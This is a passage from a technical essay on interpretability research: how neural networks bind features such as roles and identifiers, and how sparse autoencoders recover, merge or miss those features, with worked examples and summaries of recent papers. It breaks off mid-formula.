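### Matrix binding and echo features

Matrix binding uses one fixed matrix per role:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the vector of the animal on top and y is the vector of the animal underneath. Suppose A turns (p, q) into (p, 0, q, 0) and B turns it into (0, p, 0, q). The two scenes then have the same codes as under Smolensky's scheme. Matrices can reproduce these codes because multiplying an animal's vector by a fixed role vector is a linear operation.

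Now suppose a network has m features in nearly perpendicular directions, and A and B are random rotations. Then Av₁, Av₂, … will be nearly perpendicular to one another and to Bv₁, Bv₂, …. An SAE therefore can't distinguish r from a sparse sum of 2m unrelated features. An ideal dictionary for 1,000 features has 2,000 latents, including one for "duck on top" and another for "duck underneath". Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies echo features. A list with three positions would produce three copies of each feature, and a tree could produce more.

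This dictionary contains the outcome, since different latents are active for the two scenes. It also contains the constituents, but nothing in it connects the two duck latents, so it shows the relation only to someone who already knows that both are about ducks. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for the matrix that connects them, which turns Av into Bv for every feature v. If a single linear transformation mapped many latents to their partners, that would be strong evidence for echo features and would help researchers organise the dictionary. It would also distinguish a reusable relation from a collection of templates, because a matrix estimated from ducks and capybaras should predict the direction for "dog underneath".

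The dictionary doesn't show how the network determined which animal was on top. In matrix binding, "duck on top" adds the same vector to r whatever is underneath, so the interaction contrast is zero. The configural part of the computation comes earlier, when the network assigns the roles. In a transformer, attention heads could supply the matrices, since they transform information as they copy it between positions. An attribution graph built with frozen attention patterns would show the copying but not why the heads attended to those positions.

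Matrix binding can't record which items go together when one vector describes more than one pair. For a duck on a capybara and a dog on a cat, the code is the sum of "duck on top", "dog on top", "capybara underneath" and "cat underneath". A duck on a cat and a dog on a capybara have the same code. A network can avoid this ambiguity by storing the pairs at different tokens or by using a different code.

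### Why the best predictor may not be the best control

Echo features could also cause trouble for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token:

t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for toxic content, then after this layer v represents toxicity in the current token and Av represents toxicity in the previous one.

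Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless word such as "the". If the word before it is toxic, this shows up only along Av, so the probe learns Av and may predict toxicity perfectly. But suppose the toxicity of the model's next word depends on 3p + q, where p and q are the activation's strengths along v and Av. Moving the activation one unit in the best direction, three parts v to one part Av, changes this score by √10, or about 3.16. Moving it one unit along Av changes the score by only 1, less than a third as much.

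Trained models show such a gap. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best direction for steering the model in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguished SAE latents that track patterns in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output, and found that few do both. Discarding latents with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold.

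Echo features would explain these results, but other explanations are possible. A probe can rely on any cue that accompanies a concept, including one that later layers ignore, and it could do so even in a network with no binding.

### Outer products

A network could also multiply the animals by each other instead of by roles. The outer product xyᵀ is a grid in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of x times the j-th number of y. With the two-number vectors above, the grid for a duck on a capybara has a single 1 in the top right corner, and the grid for a capybara on a duck has it in the bottom left. Multiplying the first grid by the capybara vector gives the duck vector. This code also handles the scene with four animals, because "duck on capybara" and "duck on cat" are separate terms.

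Two vectors of 1,000 numbers produce a grid of a million numbers, so most schemes of this type project the grid back down to the original length, which introduces some error when recovering the parts. After the projection, each combination of an upper and a lower feature has its own direction. There can be up to m² of these directions, or a million for m = 1,000.

Most of these combinations would be rare in the training data. Suppose each scene has one animal on top and one underneath, chosen independently from 1,000 equally common kinds. In a million scenes, each kind would be on top about 1,000 times, but each combination would appear only once on average, and about 37 per cent of combinations would never appear.

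Real features vary in frequency. Suppose their frequencies fall off roughly as word frequencies do, with the second most common feature half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. In a million scenes, about 91 per cent of the million combinations would then be expected to appear less than once, and only about 950 would be expected to appear 100 times or more. Even in a billion scenes, about half would be expected to appear fewer than 100 times. Large dictionaries have millions of latents, but a language model surely has far more than 1,000 features to combine.

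An SAE would therefore learn latents for common combinations and leave the rest in the reconstruction error. Wattenberg and Viégas call such undiscovered features dark matter. In their example, "inspiring architecture", each part may be common enough for a dictionary to learn while the combination is too rare.

So the dictionary contains the outcome only for common pairs, each with its own conjunction latent, such as "duck on capybara". The code doesn't show that this latent is related to "duck on dog". The latents' directions do contain that structure, and Wattenberg and Viégas hope for a method that could factor such latents into their parts. PolySAE, a dictionary whose decoder includes products of latents, is one attempt to represent combinations without a separate latent for each. To compute the outcome, the network must have multiplied the two animals' vectors or done something equivalent,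 but a list of pair latents doesn't reveal where.

The dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* provides weak evidence for outer products. It has no general latent for English prepositions, but it has one for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. This evidence is weak because the sparsity penalty can produce such latents even in a network that only adds.

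### Identifier vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models link related items in a text through matching identifiers, much as databases often link records. They gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a pair of matching identifier vectors to "Alice" and "France", and a different pair to "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

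To test this, they estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to switch the identifiers inside LLaMA-30b. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text.

| Identifiers switched on | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
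| Names and countries | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Switching the identifiers on either the names or the countries reversed the answers, and switching both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the match between identifiers, at least in these texts.

An identifier doesn't have to mean anything by itself. If Alice and France both carry the number 3 while Bob and Thailand carry 7, swapping the 3s and 7s leaves every fact unchanged. Checking whether two identifiers match is also a configural computation. With only two possible identifiers, the check has the same form as the two-distance task that Zeng and colleagues gave their networks, so no sum of separate contributions from the two tokens can detect a match.

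An SAE normally describes one token at a time. It may have latents for Alice and for France, but neither token's activation contains the fact that they belong together, so the dictionary has the constituents but not the outcome or the relation. A circuit could explain the answer only if it included the comparison, which attention probably carries out in a small query-key subspace, a set of directions used to match one token with another. Wattenberg and Viégas add that the identifiers could be effectively random from one text to the next, as long as they stay far apart. Dictionary learning might then find no useful pattern in them.

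That last worry now looks exaggerated. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied longer texts in which each item has several properties, such as a table manufactured in Australia and a brush designed in France. At the word "France", they could read off both the type of relation and the item's place in the order of introduction, using only two to five dimensions of a middle layer. The activations formed a rough grid, with one cell for each combination, such as "second item, second relation". Moving an activation across the grid changed the model's answers as expected, while disturbing it along random directions had little effect.

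These identifiers represent order of mention, so an SAE could in principle learn latents for them. But Dai and colleagues found the grid by regression on known labels, which is much easier than discovering it without labels. A researcher who found a latent for "second item mentioned" would still have to compare tokens to learn what belonged to the brush.

### Binding in trained language models

In long lists, models use more than order of mention to retrieve a relation. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models up to 20 statements such as "Ann loves pie" and then asked who loves pie. They copied the model's state at the end of one text into its run on another, choosing the texts so that each possible mechanism would lead to a different answer. Position controlled the answer for the first and last statements, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's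 behaviour for those in the middle, where the model also relied on the partner word ("pie") and on a direct pointer to the answer ("Ann").

In one small model, a formula that added these three influences matched the predicted probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all the answers as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models. A dictionary may therefore have to handle several codes at once, even for one sentence.

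The best evidence for matrix binding comes from grammatical roles. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained tensor-product codes to imitate the activations of seven language models, then replaced the activations with the imitations to see whether the information survived. At the full stop after a simple sentence, a code with subject, verb and object roles preserved the whole sentence, as judged by a separate decoder. When they replaced the activations of OpenAI's GPT-OSS for the whole input in six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and grammar, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

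The codes also allowed precise edits. McCoy and colleagues took the activations for "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the economists had been polite. Edits that moved an adjective like this worked 98 per cent of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90 per cent. When they edited only the token concerned, changing a word still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. Information about structure is apparently spread over many tokens, which is a problem for a dictionary that describes each token separately.

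A network could have learned "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated features. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings of word and role while fitting the code, then tested it on sentences that contained them. The code did far better than an unsystematic one could have. This is close to the test Wattenberg and Viégas proposed, because the code can predict the direction for a new pairing only if the same transformation applies to many words. However, the researchers chose the roles themselves, and the code could imitate the model well even if the model doesn't compute tensor products.

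Under matrix binding, replacing the duck on top with a dog changes the code by the same vector whatever is underneath, while with outer products the change depends on which animal is underneath. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) compared sentences that differed only in their subject, and found that the resulting changes in the text model ModernBERT's representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. This favours matrix binding, at least for short sentences with a fixed pattern.

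Zhang and McCoy also turned their tensor-product codes into SAEs with one latent for each pairing of word and role. Their sentences used 77 occupations, each of which could be the subject or the object, so these SAEs contain 77 pairs of echo features. The SAEs explained about 96 per cent of the variance on average. Ordinarily trained SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well, and their latents matched the pairings with scores between 73 and 98 per cent. The score is the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence with the pairing than on one without it.

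But the score is a poor test for echo features. A latent that is active for "actor" in either role would score over 99 per cent on "actor as subject", because few of the other sentences mention an actor. A stricter test would use only sentences that mention an actor and check whether the latent is active for one role but not the other.

A dictionary without echo features cannot represent the roles, as Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) found in three language models in *A Bag of Concepts?*. Their dictionary had one direction for each word in the vocabulary, chosen because it tends to make the model output that word. A probe on the full activation at the end of a sentence about, say, a doctor and a nurse could tell who had done what to whom with about 98 per cent accuracy. When they kept only the 16 most active word directions, accuracy fell to between 57 and 59 per cent, below that of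 a random subspace of the same size. Such a dictionary could not show whether a model plans to deceive its user or the reverse.

An SAE can learn "doctor as the one giving treatment", so it might do better. The 98 per cent also doesn't show that the probe had found a role signal that works for any pair of occupations. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence was below chance even with the full activation, though they attribute this to the set-up of the test.

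SAE latents may combine less neatly on ordinary text than on these templates. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that sets of active latents behaved compositionally on synthetic inputs, but that on natural text, changes in the set did not match changes in meaning.

### Binding in models that process pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, seem to use a spatial version of identifiers. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that these models track which colour belongs to which shape using location indices that don't depend on what the objects are. When a model mistook a red square and a blue circle for a blue square and a red circle, the researchers could trace the error to a failure of these indices. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the main signal about spatial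 order comes from the part of the model that processes the picture, and that the language part adds a weaker one. Amplifying these signals corrected binding errors on natural images.

Such errors are common. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) notes that vision models bind much worse than the brain does, especially when objects are crowded together or share properties. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) eliminated the errors on new tasks by training models to point to objects one at a time using coordinates. This moves part of the binding out of the activations and into the model's written output, which can be read without a dictionary.

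If a relation is missing from a vision model's dictionary, the SAE may therefore have failed to capture it, or the model may never have represented it. Before attributing the absence to the SAE, a researcher should check that the model can distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck, and that a probe can recover the difference from the activations on which the SAE was trained.

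## Sparse autoencoders tested on data with known features

It is hard to say why a feature is missing from a trained model's dictionary, because nobody has a complete list of the features the model uses. Researchers who make synthetic data know every feature in it. They pick a set of feature directions, decide how often and how strongly each feature is active, and add the directions together to make artificial activations. After training an SAE on these activations, they can check whether each latent matches a known feature.

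A dictionary can fail in two ways. In a recovery failure, the features combine by addition, so a correct dictionary exists, but training produces a different one. In an expression failure, the features don't combine by addition, so separate latents can't reconstruct the activation even if each one is correct. An example from the work on PolySAE is "Starbucks", whose meaning isn't the sum of the meanings of "star" and "coffee". Synthetic activations made by adding features can reveal only recovery failures, because the interaction contrast between any two features is zero by construction.

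### Why one latent can be cheaper than two

In the duck and capybara example, the sparsity penalty could favour one latent for a pair even if the network only added the two features. The reconstruction error can also favour a single latent. Let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular directions of length 1. A blue square then has the activation blue + square, with length √2 ≈ 1.41. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus λ times the total strength of the latents, with λ = 0.2. The penalty then makes the best value for each strength λ/2 = 0.1 lower than the true one.

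| | Latents for "blue" and "square" | Latent for "blue square" |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.31 |
| Squared error | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Penalty | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Loss | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Merging features into one latent per combination has the disadvantage of requiring a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes, which need six latents if each colour and shape has its own, or nine if each pair does. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the numbers are 200 and 10,000. A large dictionary therefore has more room for merged latents than a small one.

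### A toy model with two colours and two shapes

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the smallest possible case. Every input had one feature from each of two pairs, which we can call blue/red and square/circle. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with blue opposite red on one axis and square opposite circle on the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations, using five learning rates and five penalty weights.

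When the colour and the shape always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned pairs such as "blue square". Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found any separate feature. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. Including inputs with only a colour or only a shape helped, but the SAEs didn't reliably find the four features even when such inputs made up 75 per cent of the data.

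A reader of Anders and colleagues' post objected that when the strengths are equal, every activation lies on a diagonal between the axes, so the diagonals are the data's real directions. Anders agreed that the dataset's features were not the intended ones. The objection is right, because an SAE receives only activations, and nothing in them would show that colour and shape are separate.

The other two datasets are better tests. To work out which dictionary the penalty favours, one can compare the average total strength each needs for perfect reconstruction when strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

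| Inputs | Four separate latents | Four pair latents |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Colour and shape, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Colour or shape alone in 75% of inputs, both in the rest | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The pair latents give a lower loss than the separate latents in the first two rows, so an SAE trained to minimise the loss should learn them. In the third row the separate latents give the lower loss, so SAEs that learned pairs there had not minimised it. Another reader of the post suspected that SAEs this small get stuck in poor solutions.

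Pair latents can also be misleading. To represent an input with blue at 0.9 and square at 0.6, the pair dictionary needs "blue square" at 1.06 and "blue circle" at 0.21, even though the input contains no circle. "Blue circle" is active because the network stores circle as the opposite of square, so the dictionary represents a faint square as partly a circle.

Anders and colleagues expected the problem to shrink with larger sets of features. With n colours and n shapes, each colour appears in one input out of n but each pair in only one out of n², so pairs become too rare to justify their own latents as n grows. Features that nearly always occur together might still merge into one latent.

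### Taking latents apart

Real models have no known features to check against, but researchers can compare SAEs with one another. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent duplicated information already there. Some of these duplicates resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

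To break such latents into components, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. It rebuilt the "Einstein" vector from latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. For the Android operating system, it used latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

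Many latents in large dictionaries therefore share components, but this doesn't show where the latents came from. The sparsity penalty may have merged features that GPT-2 only added together. In that case the "Einstein" vector should be roughly the sum of its components, but the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the dictionary vectors. The rest could come from a joint effect that the network computed, a feature for Einstein himself, or the error from describing a vector with only four components. The network presumably distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists, but the components listed above, apart from the initial letter, would describe Max Planck almost as well.

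A meta-SAE helps with the second of the three questions to ask of any dictionary, which is whether the dictionary shows the constituents and their relation. It can connect a conjunction latent to other latents with the same constituents. But it may not show the relation. Latents for "duck on capybara" and "capybara on duck" could both break down into "duck" and "capybara", unless the dictionary has echo features with separate directions for the two roles.

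### Adding one feature to another

If latents stand for separate features, adding a feature to an input should activate some latents without affecting the others. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this with a toy model that has 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions. The features' directions are nearly perpendicular, each feature is active 20 per cent of the time, and each input is the sum of its active features' directions. The researchers trained SAEs with 8 to 100 latents on 15 million of these inputs. They then gave each SAE two features, separately and together, and compared the latents active for the pair with all those active for either feature alone.

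Three scores measured the match: the share of expected latents that were active, the share of active latents that were expected, and the overall overlap. Most scores were between 0.8 and 1. When narrow SAEs scored lower, it was usually because some expected latents were inactive, and few unexpected ones were active. Results were similar in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features if the SAE was wide enough.

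These scores measure consistency, not correctness. A useless SAE with one latent active on every input would get a perfect score, because the set of active latents would never change. The researchers give a similar warning about their narrowest SAEs, in which many inputs may share the same few latents. The toy model therefore shows that latents can combine in an orderly way when features add, but not that the latents match the features.

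Latents in real language models were much less orderly. The researchers compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, typically between 20 and 60 per cent of the latents active on the noun alone switched off when it was described with adjectives, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

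Feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one, can't be the main cause of the losses, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost latents in much the same way. The researchers also calculated that accidental overlap between dictionary vectors was unlikely to explain such large losses. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model had represented those properties before they disappeared from the noun.

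The SAE may be right to drop these latents, because "shovel" follows "a" in the first sentence and "yellow" in the second. A latent for "noun straight after an article", for example, should switch off. The experiment compares only sets of latents, so it can't distinguish a change in the network from a mistake by the SAE. The interaction contrast of the activations would help. A researcher could measure how adding "yellow" changes the activation on "shovel" and compare this with the change on "bucket". If the two changes were equal, the effects of adjective and noun would be additive, and the lost latents would suggest that the SAE had failed to recover features. If they differed, the network would have combined the words in a way that separate latents for "yellow" and "shovel" could not express.

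### Combinations missing from the training data

A dictionary with merged latents might describe its training data well but fail when familiar features appear in new combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using activations made by adding random directions, usually ten at a time. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during the test. The task was to judge from the latents whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5.

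An SAE has to learn a dictionary and work out which latents are active on each input, and it could fail at either step. Its encoder works out the active latents in a single pass, using weights learned in training. Per-sample sparse coding does this without a trained encoder. It starts with every latent's strength at zero and adjusts the strengths over a hundred or more rounds, until the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty stops falling. Barin-Pacela and colleagues combined each method with different dictionaries, including an "oracle", the true dictionary used to make the data. For each combination, they paired each feature with its best-matching latent and measured the correlation between the estimated strengths and the true ones.

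| Dictionary | Method for finding strengths | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | Sparse coding | 0.95 or more |
| Learned with sparse coding | Sparse coding | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | Sparse coding | 0.15 to 0.4 |

The high score in the first row means the problem is solvable. Replacing the SAE's encoder made little difference, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the learned dictionary is the limiting factor. Its vectors had about the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions.

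The top-k SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of latents active, is an exception. With 100 features, its dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and sparse coding with this dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. In another experiment with 100 features, top-k SAEs using their own encoders scored only 0.35 to 0.45 even on familiar combinations. The encoder therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than the dictionary for top-k SAEs with 100 features.

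More training data helped sparse coding much more than it helped SAEs. With 100 features, the score of dictionaries learned with sparse coding rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 activations. SAEs barely improved, or even got worse, with up to 100,000 activations.

With 5,000 features, both methods failed to find the right directions, while the oracle still did well. Barin-Pacela and colleagues see this as a sign that learning large dictionaries is the main unsolved problem. But these experiments used only 5,000 training activations with ten features in each, so each feature appeared about ten times. Features appeared about as often in the 100-feature experiment with 100 activations, and sparse coding scored only 0.5 there too. Too few examples may therefore partly explain the failure with 5,000 features. For comparison, Leask and colleagues trained their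 SAEs on 300 million tokens.

Linear probes also had difficulty with new combinations. In the 100-feature experiment, probes on the raw activations classified feature 1 correctly 68 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for sparse coding with a learned dictionary. The features in this data add perfectly, so a probe's failure on new combinations doesn't show that features interact. The difficulty comes from storing many features in few dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million features with 100 active at once. A nonlinear method could recover them from about 920 dimensions, but a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one.

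On eight text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8 per cent for sparse coding, 95.6 for raw activations and 94.6 for the SAE. These gaps are small, and none of the tasks withholds combinations of features, so they don't test for the failure found in the synthetic data. Dorrell comes closer to testing for it by applying an SAE to unfamiliar text. The GPT-2 latents that satisfied the optimality conditions on English web text began to violate them on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, because the dictionary suited the combinations of features in its training text but not those in the new text. For example, a latent for French loan words was active throughout much of the French text, including every time a latent for words such as "as" and "like" was active.

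### Would a larger dictionary help?

The theoretical answer depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Dorrell studies a penalty on total strength, as in the "blue square" calculation. Under this penalty, a new latent can lower the loss as long as some activation has an error longer than λ/2, which is 0.1 in that calculation. With separate latents for "blue" and "square", each strength is 0.1 too low, so the combined error has a length of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, and adding a "blue square" latent can lower the loss. With that latent, the error is exactly 0.1, so adding more latents doesn't help.

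The same reasoning applies to any activation that needs two latents, regardless of what the network computed. If the dictionary is wide enough, splitting can continue until every direction in the data has its own latent or, in the extreme case, every activation does.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for SAEs that limit the number of active latents. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features drawn from a very large set. They prove that if these features occur in every combination, with freely varying strengths, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active latents. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active latents on some inputs.

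Merging the features doesn't help here because their strengths vary. A "blue square" vector contains blue and square in a fixed ratio, so something strongly blue and faintly square needs a second latent to correct the ratio, and merging saves nothing. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree".

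Peng and colleagues also prove that, under similar conditions, a dictionary too small for all the atomic features still recovers the most common ones. Features in small dictionaries should therefore also appear in larger ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the vectors in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary.

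Some latents split as dictionaries grew, then recovered in the largest ones. In a dictionary with 512 latents, the latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96 per cent of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents the figure fell to 24 per cent, because other latents were active on words with particular prefixes instead. With 131,072 it was back to 95 per cent. The largest SAEs could also use 128 latents at a time, compared with 32 for the small ones, and the splitting disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised the limit for the small ones. Some of the merging in published dictionaries may therefore result from too strict a limit on active latents.

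This doesn't contradict Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs used a penalty. By Dorrell's argument, a penalty should lead to more merging as the dictionary grows. A latent that persists in larger dictionaries also isn't necessarily atomic, since a latent for a conjunction could persist just as well if the two features often occur together.

Peng and colleagues' guarantees also don't cover the joint effect in the worked example, the direction w that appears only when the duck and the capybara are both present. Their main theorems require that, for any two features, each sometimes appears without the other, but w never appears without the duck. They also prove a version for hierarchies, in which a "labrador" feature always comes with "dog", but it allows each feature only one parent, and w has two, the duck and the capybara. A small dictionary is also less likely to recover w, because it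 recovers common features first and w is rarer than either animal.

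## What the reconstruction error contains

If a joint effect has its own direction in a network's activations and no latent covers that direction, the effect ends up in the reconstruction error, as ab·w did in the duck and capybara example. The rare combinations that outer-product binding creates would end up there too. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the error contained up to 35 per cent of the variance, so it could hold a lot of information. One hypothesis is therefore that configural information collects in the error, so the size of the error indicates how much of that information a dictionary misses.

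However, the error could also contain ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn, random noise, or mistakes by the SAE itself.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error a linear regression can predict. They used 329 published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language models. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. They fit the regressions on 150,000 of the remaining activations, which numbered about 247,000, and tested them on the rest.

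Let e = x − x̂ be the error. One regression predicted its squared length from the activation x, and explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance. The other predicted the error vector itself:

e ≈ Bx + k

Here B is a matrix and k is a constant vector. The R² of this regression, averaged over the dimensions of the activation, ranged from 15 to 72 per cent. It was lower for dictionaries that had more latents or had more of them active at once.

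Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They measure nonlinear error as the share of the activations' variance that remains unexplained when the prediction is added to the reconstruction:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx + k)

For example, if an SAE leaves 25 per cent of the variance unexplained and the regression predicts two fifths of that, the linear error is 10 per cent of the total variance and the nonlinear error is 15 per cent.

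In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, provided the number of active latents was about the same. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total error in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. On that curve, about 31 per cent of the variance is unexplained with 16,000 latents and 22 per cent with a million. The curve would level off at 18.6 per cent, though this is an extrapolation beyond the largest SAEs.

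To see whether linear and nonlinear error differ in content, Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose two errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for linear error. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, judged by how well a language model could use a description of a latent to predict where it was active. These differences are small, and the nonlinear error evidently has some structure, since an SAE can explain 41 per cent of its variance.

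Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three components: features the dictionary hasn't learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and "introduced" error, which arises when the SAE gets the directions or strengths of learned features slightly wrong. They think the linear error consists mostly of the first two and the nonlinear error mostly of the third. If so, most of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE rather than from information the network stored, configural or otherwise.

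In a test on artificial activations, the estimates of dense and introduced error correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added to imitate each. Choosing the latents' strengths with a slower, more accurate method reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so the SAE's encoder is probably not the main source of nonlinear error. The cause could be the dictionary vectors, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found with synthetic data, or too strict a limit on the number of active latents. The nonlinear error did shrink when the limit was higher.

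### A joint effect can be linear error

Nonlinear error sounds like the natural place to look for interactions, because the product ab is a nonlinear function of a and b. But the regression predicts the error from x, and x already contains the product. In the worked example,

x = a·u + b·v + ab·w, so w · x = ab and e = ab·w = (w · x)w.

The error is a linear function of the activation, so the regression predicts it perfectly. The squared length of the error is also ab, so the other regression predicts that perfectly too. The entire joint effect therefore counts as linear error. This remains true if training tilts u and v towards w, because the error is then a weighted sum of a·w, b·w and ab·w, and a linear map can recover a, b and ab from x.

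Nonlinear error can also arise in a network that only adds features together. Suppose that x = a·u + b·v, where b is 1 if a capybara is present and 0 if not, and a does the same for another animal. Suppose also that the SAE can use only one latent at a time and drops the capybara when both animals are present. The error is then ab·v. If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, the best linear prediction of ab from a and b is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4. This prediction is off by 1/4 in every case, which leaves a third of the error's variance unexplained.

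A curved feature can produce nonlinear error without interacting with another feature. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has eight latents spaced evenly around the circle, with one active at a time. A point halfway between two latents is 22.5° from each, so the error there has length sin 22.5°, or about 0.38. If all times are equally common, a linear map can predict only about 5 per cent of the error's variance.

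| What the network stores | Dictionary | Error | Share a linear map predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck, capybara and a joint effect | u and v | ab·w | 100% |
| Duck and capybara, added | u and v, one active at a time | ab·v | 67% |
| A point on a circle | Eight latents, one active at a time | Gap to the nearest latent | 5% |

Only the first network computes an interaction, and it is the only one with no nonlinear error.

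Real networks, however, probably store more features than they have dimensions. Engels and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, about 100 of them active at a time. Their imitation of an SAE left out some features and rebuilt the others exactly, but a linear regression still could not fully predict what was missing. A missing feature can therefore contribute to both kinds of error, whether it stands for a labrador or for a duck with a capybara. But Engels and colleagues consider random directions a poor model of real activations, and their simulation with an SAE's own dictionary vectors behaved more as they expected.

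Computing the interaction contrast for both the activations and the errors is a better test than splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts. In the first row of the table, both contrasts equal w, so the network computed a joint effect that the SAE did not capture. In the second row, the contrast is zero for the activations and v for the errors, so the SAE created the interaction. Engels and colleagues measured neither contrast.

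The contrast should use the vectors themselves and not their lengths. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analyse what happens when latents with overlapping directions are active together. They define the effective interference between latents i and j as

I_ij = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × average of fᵢfⱼ,

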